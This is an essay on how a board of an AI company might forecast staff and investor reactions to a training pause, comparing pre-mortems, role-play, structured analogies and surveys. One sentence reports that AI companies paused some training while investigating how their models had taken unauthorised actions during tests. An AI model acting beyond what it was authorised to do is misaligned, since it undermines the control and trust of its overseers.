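The *Pacing the Frontier* statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later passed 1,300. Signing carried little risk, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it himself, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and it did not call for anyone to slow down yet. The count shows that concern was widespread and respectable, but it is very weak evidence of how many people would defy an employer.

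Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, two months before any would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He objected to what the race would lead to, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors.

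His resignation prompted people who stayed to speak up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If Marks is right, a pause at Anthropic would have defenders among senior staff, the people colleagues are most likely to follow.

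David Robinson left OpenAI within a month of Coxon's announcement. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

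In November there were signs that many more people than the two who resigned shared these worries. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit first. Two dozen sources are enough to establish that such a debate exists, but not whether 10% or 60% of staff are on one side of it, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than average. But if Kuran is right, some of those who say nothing may agree with them.

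For a board in this position, a pause might reduce resignations, because some researchers would leave if training continued. If the most worried researchers leave one by one, as Hirschman's first argument predicts, each departure removes a likely supporter of the next pause and leaves the remaining staff slightly more hostile to it on average.

Staff who want restraint also find it harder to act together. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 could all have gone to Microsoft, but a rival's job offer is little help to someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. Most of his former colleagues would have to give up their careers as well as their shares to do the same, so their thresholds for resigning are probably high even when they object strongly. They are more likely to press for restraint from inside, and this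 can work. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated how their models had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

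## Pre-mortems

In a *pre-mortem*, planners assume that their plan has failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method because people with doubts tend to keep quiet when everyone else is keen to start. McDermott (2023), who once worked at Klein's company, describes how Klein demonstrated this problem to a class in 2022. He gave the class time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. McDermott had noticed something odd in the order of events but had assumed that Klein had a reason for it.

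Directors can make the same assumption about a pause. A director who suspects that the head of research will resign may say nothing, assuming that the chair has already spoken to her.

### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the standard version. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on his 2003 book, adds timings. Together they give these steps:

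1. The team learns the plan. The exercise comes after the briefing but before the work begins.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed completely. In the 2003 version the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so bad that the team members no longer speak to one another, but the ball is too cheap to show the cause.
3. Everyone spends about three minutes alone, writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones that would normally be impolitic to mention.
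4. Each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round the room until a shared list contains everything.
5. The team revises the plan to deal with the two or three most serious items and schedules another meeting for the rest. It rereads the list every three or four months.

A pre-mortem takes about an hour. Having people write separately before they talk keeps the first confident speaker from setting the topic for everyone else. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention.

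### Aiming the exercise at people

Under Klein's instructions, people explain why the plan failed, and they draw on what they know best. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) found that game developers mainly cited design implementation, team communication and the game's complexity. A board considering a three-month training pause could likewise spend its pre-mortem on test schedules and computing costs.

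To forecast reactions, the facilitator can give each participant one stakeholder and a fixed period. The stakeholder should be a named person, because it is hard to write a believable story about what "investors" did on Tuesday morning. A session might go like this:

1. The facilitator hands out the draft announcement and says that the board published it 72 hours ago and the pause has collapsed.
2. Each participant writes alone for ten minutes about what their stakeholder did in those 72 hours, including whom they called first and what they had heard by then. The most important stakeholders go to two participants each, who don't compare notes.
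3. Participants read their stories aloud without debate. The group marks any point where one story depends on another, such as a researcher who resigns only after a rival calls.
4. The group turns the decisive event in each story into a question that somebody can score.
5. The facilitator withdraws the assumption that the pause failed. Everyone then privately writes two probabilities for each question, one assuming the pause and one assuming business as usual.
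6. The board changes the plan or goes and finds out what it didn't know, and everyone forecasts again.

Here are some invented results:

| Event in the story | Question | What to check before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The head of research told her team that nobody had consulted her | Will she defend the pause at the first staff meeting? | Ask her |
| A rival offered jobs to the whole training team | Will a competitor publicly offer to hire ten or more staff within 72 hours? | Which rivals are hiring, and how fast they have moved before |
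| An investor rang two directors, and one of them wavered | Will any director who voted for the pause ask to reopen the vote within 72 hours? | What each director would do if half the staff threatened to leave |
| The cloud supplier promised the idle chips to another customer | Will the supplier reassign any reserved chips within 72 hours? | The contract's terms on unused capacity |

The first and third questions would have been the important ones at OpenAI, where Murati did not defend the dismissal and Sutskever changed sides.

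Withdrawing the assumption in step 5 is essential. When people are told to assume a failure and explain it, they describe what failure would look like, not how likely it is. Suppose participants think that 80% of failed pauses would involve a revolt by researchers, and that the chance of failure is 23%. The chance that the pause fails with such a revolt is then 0.8 × 0.23, or about 18%. The exercise can help participants estimate the 80%, but they have to estimate the 23% some other way.

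Detailed stories are also less likely to come true than they seem. If a story has four steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 6% chance. The question should therefore be about the one step that would endanger the pause.

A more serious objection to this version is that it asks participants to imagine another person's point of view, and Eyal, Steffel and Epley found no consistent evidence that doing so makes people's judgements more accurate. The stories are probably most useful for deciding what to ask and whom. In the first row of the table, the head of research's answer would be far more useful than the story that prompted the question.

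### The 30% claim

Advocates of the pre-mortem often cite a 30% figure. Klein wrote that *prospective hindsight*, looking back on a future event as if it had already happened, makes people 30% better at working out why things will turn out as they do. He credited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Other writers have since made the claim stronger. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how clinics help patients stop smoking, describes the result as a 30% gain in accuracy at identifying future outcomes.

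In a study that Jason Collins describes in his online review *The premortem*, people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. If one group of directors lists ten reasons for a staff revolt and another lists thirteen, the three extra reasons could all be nonsense.

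### More reasons and less confidence

Later experiments mostly support the more modest claim that a pre-mortem produces more reasons, though the result depends on what it is compared with. Researchers at Michigan Technological University asked 72 people to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case. The number of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. In another experiment there, 82 people judged a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the pre-mortem did produce more reasons. The methods also led people to different kinds of reasons, so a board that can spare half an hour might learn something from using both.

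The evidence that pre-mortems lower confidence is better. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, and the others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique or were in a control group. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list.

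Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who judged a university's plan to make everyone change their password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference, but the result is mildly encouraging for a board that can't gather everyone in one room.

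*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest test, which had less favourable results. In three studies and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and no more likely than the others to act on it, for example by researching further or changing their prediction.

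A board could fall into the same habit of blaming others. It is more comfortable to write that a rival poached the researchers than that the directors gave them no reasons for the pause. The facilitator could require at least half of each person's reasons to begin with "we".

Lowering people's confidence improves their forecasts only if they were overconfident, and an experiment that measures only confidence can't show whether they were. Suppose a pre-mortem raises a board's estimate of the chance of reversal from 10% to 30%. If the true chance is 60%, the board's expected Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.33. If the true chance is 10%, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. Both estimates are below the break-even point of about 36% in the earlier example, so the board would order the pause with either one. That would be the wrong decision if the true chance is 60%.

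### Better plans

In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff compared how pre-mortems and brainstorming affect the quality of plans. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the results. Collins reports that the pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

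The pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting serious risks that had gone unnoticed in the historical case behind the scenario. This experiment comes closer than any other here to checking a pre-mortem against what really happened. But it used a single case, and 101 people in teams of that size make at most 25 teams, so a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, also compares the two techniques on a plan to upgrade a system. It reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that the pre-mortem had no clear advantage in others.

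*Premortem light* (2016) reports an experiment in which 48 cadets in a university's officer training programme planned and carried out six field challenges in small teams. The teams used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and their usual method for the rest. With the pre-mortem they made better plans and fewer errors, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, without taking longer overall. This is good evidence that a pre-mortem can improve performance, at least on physical tasks. The experiment did not test whether it helps people forecast the reactions of staff, investors or partners, who may decide to resist an intervention when it is announced.

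Finding a problem in a pre-mortem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The ten game development teams (68 people) in the study by Roose and colleagues produced an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, yet few teams scaled them back.

### Accuracy, and predictions about people

None of these experiments showed that a pre-mortem makes probability estimates more accurate. Gandhi and colleagues studied predictions about a basketball playoff, which can be scored for accuracy, but their results are about confidence, blame and action.

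None of the experiments asked participants to predict how particular people would react to a decision and then checked the answers. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) summarises two others that come a little closer. In 2009 Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa had 111 auditors from a large accounting firm look for possible fraud, and the pre-mortem led to more and better risks than brainstorming did. Fraud is something people decide to do and try to hide, but listing possible frauds well is different from correctly predicting that a certain manager will commit one. In 2017 Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford studied 187 undergraduates and found that pre-mortems improved perspective taking within student teams for a whole semester, though those students were thinking about teammates, whom they could ask.

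A recent test with language models is another reason to be cautious about listing the important factors in advance. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus many times each. The researchers compared pairs of forecasts to find the factual questions on which the two disagreed, and also asked models to name those questions beforehand. The advance lists matched the real disagreements less well than a random reshuffling of the same items would have, even though, for the basketball games, the model had read the scouting reports on which the forecasts were based.

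This was not a test of pre-mortems or of people, and forecasts can disagree about things that turn out not to matter. But a board that asks a chatbot why a pause might fail shouldn't assume that the answer includes the questions its forecast depends on. It would probably do better to generate a dozen complete forecasts and look at where they differ. Directors could do the same on a smaller scale by each writing a full forecast of the week after the announcement and then comparing them.

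### Shared blind spots and long lists

A pre-mortem can only collect what the participants already know or can imagine. If OpenAI's four directors had assumed that the dismissal had failed, they would very likely have thought of a staff revolt, since it is an obvious way to fail, but they would still have had little idea how likely it was. Sutskever didn't expect staff to feel strongly, and three colleagues who shared his view could not have corrected him.

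One remedy is to add "wild card" members, experienced people with no direct connection to the project, as the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG) recommends in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. For a pause that has to stay secret, the wild card could be a former employee who still has friends on the research team.

EFCOG also reviewed 39 real pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. They took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total. Of the 425 risks that projects later entered in their official registers, 74% came from the pre-mortems and the rest from more structured reviews held afterwards. The pre-mortems had an advantage in this comparison because they came first and could pick up all the obvious risks. EFCOG did not check which risks came true.

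Those sessions produced an average of 32 risks each, and the longest list had 60. Without probabilities, a director can hardly tell what such a list means for the decision and could reasonably infer very different levels of risk from it. If each of 32 independent problems has a 2% chance of making the pause fail, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. If all 32 items describe the same problem, the chance is 2%.

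EFCOG suggests that participants mark the three risks that worry them most, which shortens the list but gives no estimate of how likely each risk is. The Uncertainty Project, a website about decision-making, includes an optional step in which the team estimates probabilities for the bad outcomes. That step is the main reason for a board to hold the session if it is trying to forecast a reversal.

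### Leaders who have already decided

Tim Koller and Dan Lovallo, who write about corporate decisions, recommend holding the pre-mortem after the decision to go ahead. They say it should reduce a project's risks without reopening the decision to do it, because people speak more freely when they aren't threatening the project. They also advise against letting the chief executive or the project's champion run the session. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a great admirer of the method, who guessed that it generally wouldn't cause anyone to abandon a plan but would lead to useful adjustments.

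A pre-mortem that only refines a chosen plan is fine for a software project, but a board that is unsure whether a pause would survive needs one that can change its decision. The board should hold the pre-mortem before the vote, while the milder measure is still available, and write down beforehand what estimate of the pause's chances would make it switch to that measure. Otherwise, the directors can list many reasons the pause might fail, change only the wording of the announcement, and believe they have been careful.

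A board can also make the opposite mistake. If it spends an hour imagining how a pause could collapse and no time on what could happen without one, it will find the pause more frightening. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course from Klein's company, includes a "double-barreled" version that balances the risk of acting against the risk of doing nothing. For the pause, half the participants could explain why it collapsed within 72 hours, and the other half why the company came to regret training the model on schedule.

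Suggesting remedies can also restore confidence too quickly. In the flu experiment, after the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Some increase is reasonable if the solutions are good, but nobody had carried them out. A board might write "talk to the head of research" next to its greatest worry and immediately feel better, although when they talk she could say that she intends to resign. The board can guard against this by recording its estimate before the session, after listing the reasons and after listing the remedies, and by not counting a remedy until somebody has carried it out.

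A written list has its own dangers. Miller and Rosenblum, who have used the method on American defence strategies, warn in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017) that internal opponents can quote the results against the plan, that the press may hear of them, and that participants may water the plan down in a futile effort to remove all risk. They therefore work in a small trusted group and keep no written record. A board might want to do the same if, like Sutskever, it fears leaks. But without a record, nobody can score the forecasts afterwards. A reasonable compromise is to destroy the stories and keep a sealed copy of the questions and probabilities.

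Klein has complained that people misuse his method, and wrote a paper about it with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street*. They discuss the paper in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the investor podcast Capital Allocators. The easiest way to weaken the exercise is to soften its opening. Klein's article sharply distinguishes asking what *might* go wrong, as in an ordinary critique, from announcing that the plan has failed and asking what *did* go wrong. If a board's chair opens with "does anyone see any problems with this?", the exercise becomes an ordinary meeting, and participants might not mention that the head of research could resign.

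### Devil's advocates and red teams

A *devil's advocate* is a member of the group whose job is to argue against the plan. The role is easy to arrange and guarantees that somebody will object. But the objections are easy to dismiss because everyone knows they were assigned, and they are limited to what one person can think of. *How to Conduct a Pre-Mortem*, a guide from the investment firm Permanent Equity, calls the practice inauthentic. In a pre-mortem everybody has to find fault, so nobody stands out as disloyal. The closest thing to a comparison of the two methods is the flu experiment, where Dickinson reports that a pre-mortem reduced overconfidence more than a critique did, although writing a critique alone is quite different from arguing with a board in person.

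A *red team* is a separate group that attacks the plan, often from an opponent's point of view. Its members are usually outsiders, so they are less likely to share the board's assumptions or to worry about offending the chair. Klein, who devised the pre-mortem and so isn't a neutral judge, considers pre-mortems more effective, partly because red teams use so many resources that organisations seldom bring them back for a second meeting. The outsiders may still be worth the money if a board's directors all misread the staff in the same way.

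The two methods also work together. Miller led an outside red team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. The team ran pre-mortems in a couple of dozen reviews and, by his account, learned something new every time. A board could hold its own pre-mortem first and then give outsiders the two or three questions it found hardest to answer.

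## Role-play and comparison with past cases

In a pre-mortem, a director writes down what the head of research might do after the board announces a pause. In a *simulated interaction*, people play the head of research, the directors and the investors, and argue until they reach a decision, which becomes the forecast. In *structured analogies*, experts list similar past cases, rate how similar each one is and match its outcome to one that could happen now. The organiser then derives a forecast, for example by taking the outcome of the closest case. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested both methods on real conflicts. They disguised most of the conflicts so that participants wouldn't recognise them and remember how they ended.

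### Eight real conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, ran role-plays mostly with university students. One simulated a pay dispute between striking nurses and their managers. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their own roles before they read about the dispute, put on name badges and stayed in character. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, the players picked the outcome on a printed list that matched their agreement. In 18 of the 22 groups, they picked the outcome that the real negotiators had reached.

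Other students and game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, simply read about the conflicts and picked the outcome they thought most likely. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) then added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had tried to predict. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the five earlier conflicts and the three new ones. "Chance" is the expected score from picking an outcome at random.

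| Conflict | Chance | Students judging | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners fight over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company tries to buy a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers decide whether to buy new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
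| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The averages cover 354 forecasts by students, 101 by game theorists and 105 from role-plays. Role-players did best on every conflict. The most common result among the role-play groups was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common choice was correct for three. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task were no more accurate. Green also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected the forecasts to be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

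Careful casting made little difference. In eight of the steel groups, Green gave the leading roles to "natural leaders" and the financial roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of those groups reached the same decision as in the real case, as did five of the nine groups without special casting.

### Playing a role and imagining it

Imagining how each side sees a conflict is much easier than recruiting people to act it out. In 2011, *Role Thinking* reported a test of this method on nine conflicts. Naval postgraduates, whom the researchers counted as experts, were right in 31% of 101 forecasts. Second-year students were right in 33% of 107, and guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Groups that played the roles in the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Eyal and colleagues likewise found that imagining another person's viewpoint doesn't make people better at judging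 what that person thinks.

Part of the explanation is probably that a conflict is a series of replies. If two sides take six turns between them and have three options at each turn, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible sequences. Someone imagining the conflict alone has to guess every reply, and an early mistake can make the later guesses wrong too. A role-player only has to respond to what somebody has just said or done.

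A role also biases the person who plays it, which is useful here because the real parties are biased too. Green describes a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which half the participants were told they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute, and half the defendant, before they read the case and estimated a fair judgment. Each group interpreted the same papers in its own side's favour. This may be why Armstrong (2001), in *Role playing*, recommends that players read their roles before the description of the situation. Someone who imagines both sides alone would have to hold two opposing biases at once.

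Another conflict in the 2002 study suggests that having a role helps even without an opponent. Participants predicted what a drug company's board would do about a controversial product called Panalba. The role-players were all directors, and nobody represented consumers or the regulator. The role-plays matched the real decision 76% of the time, compared with 34% for predictions by people who only read about the conflict. The directors could still argue with one another, so this doesn't fully separate the effect of the role from the effect of interaction. But Armstrong and Hutcherson had found in 1989 that giving the role descriptions to people who were only judging the conflict did not improve their forecasts.

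### Doubts about the 62%

The 105 role-plays covered only eight conflicts, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% across them. Treating the eight as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 79% for the average accuracy, but they weren't random, and Green acknowledges that he may have favoured conflicts that were easy to find information about. Still, the role-players beat the game theorists on all eight, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. We can therefore be much more confident that role-play did better than about how much better it would do on other conflicts.

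Forecasters had an easier task than a board does because they chose from a printed list of three to six outcomes, and for six of the eight conflicts the researchers wrote that list after the conflict was over. A board has to write its list beforehand and may leave out the event that matters most, such as Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff. Having a list helps every method, so it doesn't explain why role-players' forecasts were more accurate.

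Deciding which forecasts were correct also took some judgement. Green asked five people to compare the options with what had happened, and for three of the conflicts most of them thought no option matched completely. They also rated how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1, so role-play's advantage doesn't depend on scoring each forecast as simply right or wrong.

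Both researchers had a stake in the answer. Armstrong had studied role-playing since the mid-1970s, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Role playing as a forecasting tool*, and his earlier experiments supplied much of the 2002 data. In *Assessing Game Theory*, Armstrong (2002) argued that Green's design had favoured the game theorists. He left out Panalba, on which they had scored 84%, because the role-play had no opposing party. The reason is defensible, but he gave it after seeing the results, and the exclusion cut the game theorists' average in the 2002 study from 37% to 28%. With Panalba added to the table above, role-players would average 63% and game theorists 37%, so the exclusion exaggerates the gap, but role-players lead either way.

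Green also wrote several of the descriptions after the conflicts had ended. A writer who knows the ending may emphasise the details that led to it, even unintentionally. But the students who only judged the conflicts read the same descriptions and scored close to chance, so any hints must have helped mainly the people who were playing roles.

The comparison with game theory is weaker than the comparison with unaided judgement. For the 2002 study, Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and only 21 made predictions. They worked unpaid, spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and apparently built no formal models. The study therefore tested game theorists' judgement rather than a bargaining model such as Bueno de Mesquita's. Other researchers commented at the time that game theory might work better on some kinds of conflict. Green replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002) that their concerns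 didn't threaten his conclusion. In 2005 he added three conflicts to test their suggestion. Game theorists' accuracy rose to 39% on those conflicts, against 63% for role-players.

The case for role-play still depends mainly on Green and Armstrong, who worked together. In 2005 Green could find no comparisons of forecasting methods for conflicts except his own and Armstrong's. Two later tests by other researchers covered analogies and group discussion but not role-play. Independent evidence on role-play would settle more than another exchange of comments.

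### War games

Armed forces have used role-play for much longer than forecasting researchers have, but their war games are harder to score. A game may be meant to train officers or explore a plan, and the war it depicts may never happen. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said afterwards that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except kamikaze attacks. He also said that officers had played the war in many different ways. If officers play enough different games, almost any outcome will resemble one of them, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

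Armstrong's 2001 review cautiously describes successful military uses of role-playing only as "claimed". Knowledge at Wharton gives a Vietnam-era example in which a role-play indicated that bombing would not help, and decision-makers ignored it. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, also disregarded a role-play, in which its executives played the managers of competing generators in 1999, because they behaved so differently from how they had thought the market would work. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

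People remember these two exercises because the ignored warnings came true. Role-plays that gave false warnings are much less likely to be retold, so there is no success rate for war games to compare with the 62%. The stories are better evidence that organisations dismiss unwelcome results than that the results are usually correct.

### Role-playing the training pause

An adviser could simulate the pause by writing roles for the chair, the head of research, the main investor and a manager at the cloud supplier, and changing the company's name and business. Ten groups of students could then play out the week after the announcement. The staff would not have to know, which would suit a board that fears leaks as much as Sutskever did. Green estimated that ten role-plays with six players each would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours for the description.

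The board could run the exercise twice, once with an announcement of the pause that includes the worrying test results and once with an announcement that omits them. This would give it a forecast of the reactions to each announcement.

Turning the results into probabilities is harder. If six of ten groups reverse the pause, the long-run share could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, given random variation alone. Green's studies also measured how often role-plays matched the real outcome, not whether outcomes that occur in 60% of role-plays happen 60% of the time. After such a result, a board could reasonably raise its estimate from 25% to 40%, but shouldn't adopt 60% outright.

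Green chose conflicts among small numbers of decision-makers with much at stake. That describes Altman, Murati, Nadella and the directors over the weekend of the OpenAI crisis fairly well, but not the 770 employees deciding whether to sign a letter. Five people in a room can't reproduce a chain of decisions in which each person signs once enough others have. Role-players did worst on the artists' protest, which Green classed as civil unrest and which is the closest of the eight conflicts to a mass revolt. The real government gave in to the artists' demands. Thirteen of the 14 groups reached that outcome or something similar, but only four matched it exactly. They generally saw which way the dispute would go but underestimated how far the government would retreat. A board could make a similar and serious mistake if it expected only to shorten its pause but ended up abandoning it.

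### Structured analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts predict decisions in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, and those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Working together did not make experts more accurate.

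The samples were small. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003), a doctoral thesis on the same methods, reports that experts working alone were correct in about 45% of 60 forecasts made with analogies and about a third of 96 made without them. Even if all the forecasts were independent, the difference of about 12 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Analogies probably helped, but the advantage could be much smaller than it looks, and the 60% figure comes from only some of these experts.

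Two tests by other researchers also favour analogies, though neither involved a conflict like the one a board would face. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked experts to predict how many people would use two government schemes, one of which subsidised laptops for students. Experts who used a simplified version of structured analogies were 8.4% more accurate than those who used unaided judgement. Five experts who met in a restaurant, compared their analogies and agreed on a forecast were 54.4% more accurate, but a single group could have been lucky. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and colleagues (2019), who included Nikolopoulos, obtained the same ranking with 55 people who predicted the results of a disguised space mission.

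Both found that pooling analogies in a group helped, while Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration, possibly because the tasks differed. Experts estimating how many students will buy a laptop can learn from each other's figures, but experts discussing a strike may only persuade each other to accept the same explanation.

### A worked reference class

A board can also use analogies to estimate the probability that its decision will be reversed. The simplest way is to add up the similarity ratings of the cases that ended in reversal and divide by the total of all ratings. The six cases below are real, but the ratings are invented for illustration. Each rating shows, from 0 to 10, how closely the case resembles a three-month training pause ordered by a board. "Stood" means nobody reversed the decision within three months.

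| Case | Similarity | Outcome | Estimate without this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dismisses Altman, 2023 | 6 | Reversed | 17% |
| Market Basket dismisses its chief executive, 2014 | 3 | Reversed | 29% |
| Market Basket suspends him, 2025 | 2 | Stood | 41% |
| Biologists pause some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | 4 | Stood | 45% |
| Flu researchers pause risky bird-flu experiments, 2012 | 5 | Stood | 47% |
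| OpenAI withholds the full version of its GPT-2 model, 2019 | 4 | Stood | 45% |

The ratings of the reversed cases add up to 9 and all the ratings add up to 24, so the estimated chance of reversal is 9 ÷ 24, or 37.5%. In the earlier example, the pause was better than the milder measure only if that chance was below about 36%. The estimate is slightly above that, so the board should choose the milder measure.

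Without the OpenAI dismissal, the estimate falls to 3 ÷ 18, or 17%, and the pause is clearly better. A good argument for leaving it out is that OpenAI's board gave its staff no reasons, while this one plans to show them the evidence. But it is also the only one of the six cases in which AI researchers with valuable shares fought their own board. Even lowering its rating from 6 to 5 reverses the decision, because the estimate becomes 8 ÷ 23, or 35%.

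The other ratings are just as debatable. The biologists and flu researchers paused their own work voluntarily, so they had already agreed to what this board would order its staff to do. If both cases are rated 2, the estimate rises to 9 ÷ 19, or 47%. Market Basket appears twice, and two disputes at one family company are weaker evidence than two at unrelated companies would be.

Other ways of using the same table also give different answers. Relying only on the closest case, OpenAI in 2023, predicts a reversal. Counting all six cases equally gives a reversal rate of two in six, or 33%, which favours the pause. Even if the six were a random sample of similar decisions, two reversals would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

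The board should therefore report the range from 17% to 47% along with the 37.5%, and say which case accounts for most of it. It should also agree on the ratings before anyone does the arithmetic. A director who knows that one point on OpenAI's rating decides whether the pause goes ahead will find it hard to rate that case honestly.

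## Surveys, prediction markets and simulated respondents

A board can use role-plays and past cases to forecast reactions without speaking to the people concerned. Asking those people is usually more informative, as the experiment with couples showed, but it can reveal the plan. A researcher surveyed about a three-month training pause will guess that the board is considering one, and may start organising against it before the directors have read the replies. OpenAI's directors kept their plan to remove Altman secret partly because they feared a leak.

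Whether asking is worth the risk depends on how much the answer could change the decision. In the running example, the pause is worth 100 − 160*p*, where *p* is the chance of reversal, and the milder measure is worth 43. Suppose the board thinks *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. Ordering the pause without asking anyone is then worth 44 on average. If asking revealed which figure is right, the board would order the pause at 10% (worth 84) and choose the milder measure at 60% (worth 43), for an average of 63.5. If a leak would make both options worthless, asking is still better as long as the chance of a leak is below about 31%. A board that is already confident that *p* is under 20% has much less to gain from asking, because hardly any answer would change its mind.

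### Ways to ask, and what each gives away

A company can ask staff about a pause in training without revealing that it is considering one if it surveys them every quarter about several hypothetical decisions, such as a merger, a return to the office and a pause. However, the board has to start these surveys long before it needs the answer, when the evidence that would justify a pause doesn't exist yet. Because the question can't give those reasons, staff will probably react worse to it than they would to a well-explained pause. The company can also limit how many people see the question by surveying a random sample. A sample of 100 out of 770 employees has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

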